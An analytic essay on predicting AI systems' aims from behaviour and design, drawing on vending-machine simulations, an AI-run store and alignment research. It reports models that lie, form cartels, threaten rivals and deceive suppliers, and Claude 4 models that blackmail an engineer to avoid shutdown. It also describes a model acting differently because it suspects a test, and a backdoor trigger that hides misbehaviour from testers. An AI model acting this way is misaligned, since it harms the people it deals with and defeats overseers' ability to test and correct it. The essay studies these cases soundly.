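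Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine, with suppliers who may cheat it or go bankrupt and customers who demand refunds. Claude Opus 5 finished with about $11,200 on average, the highest total of any model tested at the time. *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (Novak, 2026) reports that Andon Labs also found that the model lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that it made up bids from suppliers and broke its agreements with rival agents.

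The instructions tell the model that it will be judged only on its bank balance, so a ruthless model that seems to have a different aim may be doing what it was told more competently than its predecessors did. It may also take the exercise for a game in which bluffing is allowed. A human manager with the same instructions would assume that the law still applied, and the simulation cannot show whether the model failed to assume this or assumed it and did not care. Good behaviour is no easier to interpret, because an agent that turns down a cartel may think price-fixing is wrong or may think it will be caught.

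Nor has conduct changed steadily as models improved:

- Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that this model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier ones, and had dropped their other deceptive practices. It also made less money. Novak attributes this to Anthropic's having removed some training in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents.
- Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a return to the old tactics. Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.
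- In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of the three colluded with competitors but all deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

Observing a system is even harder when it suspects it is being observed. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.2 kept wondering whether it was in a test while it ran a simulated vending machine for a year. It remembered details from the paper about the benchmark. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions, and it was partly right, since the designers had planned for both. It placed small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth. It might have poor business sense, or a capable trader might act this way when it thinks everyone it deals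 with is fake. The result is therefore weak evidence of how it would run a real shop.

Andon Labs has also opened a real store. The owners gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna hired staff, but muddled their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August 2026 Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many managers would have done so sooner, but Luna had forgotten its own lateness policy, and people had to remind it. The delay was most likely a failure of memory, which is a matter of skill, but a customer who saw only that the worker kept arriving late for weeks might have thought Luna was kind. When a reporter visited in September, the store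 had no customers and was losing money fast, according to Slashdot.

### A driverless car and the highway patrol

Waymo's driverless cars are much better at driving than Luna is at shopkeeping. The company has found that they are in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But suppose one came up behind highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on a freeway and tried to get around them.

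This would be compatible with the good safety record. A crash rate averages over millions of ordinary miles, where a car needs to see other vehicles, judge speeds and brake in time. Police rarely hold back all the traffic on a freeway, so a car could respond wrongly every time they do and barely affect the average.

It would be harder to say why the car went wrong. It might have failed to recognise the vehicles as police cars, which would be a lack of skill. It might have recognised them but not known that drivers are supposed to stay behind, which people learn from other drivers and from the prospect of a fine. Or it might have recognised the police and known the rule but still given too much weight to making progress, so that in effect its aim differed slightly from a law-abiding driver's. Someone watching from the next lane couldn't tell which of these had happened. They would assume a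 human driver who did the same was impatient, because nearly every adult knows what a patrol car is and what the police can do to them.

Waymo's engineers could investigate this better than the onlookers, because they could replay the recordings, see how the software labelled the patrol cars, change the label and find out whether the car would have stopped. That test might distinguish the first explanation from the other two. The other two would be harder to tell apart if the same network learned both what police do and how fast to get home, because it might have no part that corresponds to a rule or a wish.

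This is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot separate an agent's goals from its mistakes. The explanations predict different behaviour in other situations, such as when a patrol car is parked at the roadside or a police officer is waving traffic on. Until one of those situations arises or someone stages it, more ordinary driving provides almost no evidence about which explanation is correct.

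### Predicting a system from its design

A forecaster may do better by asking where a system's aims came from. Bostrom describes three ways to predict them, based on what the designers intended, what the system inherited from a human brain, and which aims help with almost any goal.

We can predict a machine's goal from its designers' intentions before the machine is built, but only if they succeed in giving it the goal they chose. Developers can choose what they train a model on, but they need experiments to find out what it learns to do in other situations, and the results have surprised the people who ran them.

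In fictional workplace scenarios, some Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They had considered that training might have rewarded it by accident. They now think it happened mainly because nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations, which did not teach the models how to behave when they could act on their own, for example by sending emails.

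The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaves well. Training on about 10,000 such examples reduced the rate of misconduct in three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this material.

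Training on examples that barely resembled the tests, in which the assistant gives thoughtful advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked just as well. Three million tokens of this advice matched the results of 85 million tokens of test-like dramas. The model trained on advice also behaved best on a broader set of automated checks, whereas training on the dramas had improved the test results but not much else. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had the same weakness. After training on similar dramas, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

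These results support prediction by design in one way, since good conduct can carry over from giving advice to taking action. But a forecaster would have had to know which training method the developers used, and one relying on common sense would have favoured the wrong method. Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of their methods work. They ran most of the experiments on small and medium-sized models, and they do not think these methods would stop a model learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

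Earlier training can also affect a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how they should behave, then gave them conventional training in good conduct. Two models with identical training in the last stage could end up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents. Someone who inspected only the last stage would have expected both models to have the same values.

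Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that even the better methods are not enough on their own to ensure that a model has the aims its developers intend. The methods could also become less effective as models become more capable, although the team has seen no sign of this so far. At present, we can predict a model's behavior fairly well from what its developer wants in situations like those it trained on, but much less well elsewhere.

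### Predicting a system from the characters it has read about

Bostrom suggested that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives, which would help us predict its goals, but he warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt those motives. Some researchers think language models also inherit motives in a looser way, although they are not copies of anyone.

Pierucci and colleagues summarise the version that Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah call the persona selection model. To predict text, a model must learn to imitate the many kinds of character who appear in it, from patient teachers to scheming robots. Later training picks out one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and refines it. If this is right, people can predict the assistant roughly as they predict a person, by asking what someone of that character would do.

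Some evidence from Kutasov and colleagues fits this well. The same model misbehaved considerably more when they gave the AI in a test scenario a name other than Claude. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about AIs from fiction. They therefore wrote stories in which an AI behaves admirably, and training on these reduced misconduct, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. In a larger experiment, training on such stories together with documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

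The idea that models play characters learned from human writing may also partly explain why a model running a shop said it would make deliveries in a blue blazer. Nearly everything written about shopkeepers concerns people with bodies, clothes and addresses, so a model that slips out of one character might well slip into another who makes deliveries. But nobody predicted this behaviour, and human writing contains so many characters that people can find one to match almost any behaviour afterwards. The account can predict behaviour only if it specifies in advance which character will appear, and when.

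It is also a poor explanation of behaviour that suits no character. Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes messaged each other all night, and their business talk turned into declarations of "eternal transcendence". Andon Labs saw another agent respond to unanswered refund requests by writing pages about nuclear catastrophe. In both cases the agents started as recognisable types, the motivational boss and the panicking manager. A person would have got tired or embarrassed, or a colleague would have told them to stop, but AI systems that talk mainly to one another may lack these checks.

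Marks, Lindsey and Olah themselves raise a rival possibility, that the underlying model is an agent that merely plays the assistant. Its goals might then be alien, and we could learn nothing about them from even a perfectly consistent performance. One small result suggests that the model and the character it plays are not yet the same. After training on documents about Claude's values, models gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked what Claude thinks and when they asked what "you" think. The difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. The model may simply have learned facts about Claude without always connecting them to itself, so the difference need not mean that a hidden agent disagrees with the character.

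Bostrom's remaining way of predicting a mind's goals is to look for aims that help with almost any goal. In shops, this has so far predicted only mild behaviour, as Andon Labs saw agents try to win new markets but never saw them resist being shut down.

### How well people predict

An accidental finding provided the clearest test of expert foresight. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security holes without warning them. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave disturbing answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or praising Hitler. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

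The reason for the insecure code mattered. When the user in the training examples requested insecure code for a security lesson, the model stayed normal. The team also trained a version to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, that version seemed harmless, so testers unaware of the trigger would have passed it.

Before publishing, Betley and colleagues gave AI safety researchers a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the praise of Hitler. The survey was informal, and ratings of surprise are not probability estimates. But the respondents think about how models go wrong as part of their work, and the real results surprised them even when listed as possibilities.

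The persona account now offers the explanation that training selected a malicious character, because someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways. It also explains why the classroom version did no harm. Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity associated with a toxic persona and could use it to predict which models would misbehave like this. This is progress, but it came after the surprise and requires access to the model's internals.

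Ordinary users see a model do one thing and have to judge what else it can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan showed people how one question had been answered and asked whether this changed how well they expected another to be answered. They collected about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks and compared them with what models got right. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them.

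Suppose, for example, that a right answer earns $1 and a wrong one costs $10, so it pays to use a model only if it is right more than about 91 per cent of the time. After seeing a strong model give a few impressive answers, people think it is right 95 per cent of the time on some new kind of question, when the true figure is 85 per cent. They use it and lose an average of 0.15 × $10 − 0.85 × $1 = $0.65 per question. Nobody trusts the weak model enough to use it on these questions, so it causes no losses.

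*Human Learning about AI*, by Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux, identifies a reason for such errors. People judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for a person, so they read too much into a machine's failure at an easy task or its success at a hard one. This reasoning is sensible when applied to people, since someone who can do graduate physics can nearly always price a can of drink. But it would have led someone who knew a model was good at physics to trust Claudius with the shop, and someone who started from the one-dollar Cybertruck to expect models to be useless at physics.

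Developers run systematic tests to avoid relying on such impressions, but the tests cannot rule out bad aims either. Claude Opus 4.5 never misbehaved in the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing, but Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic's auditing methods cannot yet rule out situations in which the model would choose to take catastrophic action on its own. In May 2026 they judged that models were not yet capable enough for a flaw such as a willingness to blackmail to be catastrophic. Because that judgment depends on the models' limited abilities, it has to be made again for each more capable model.
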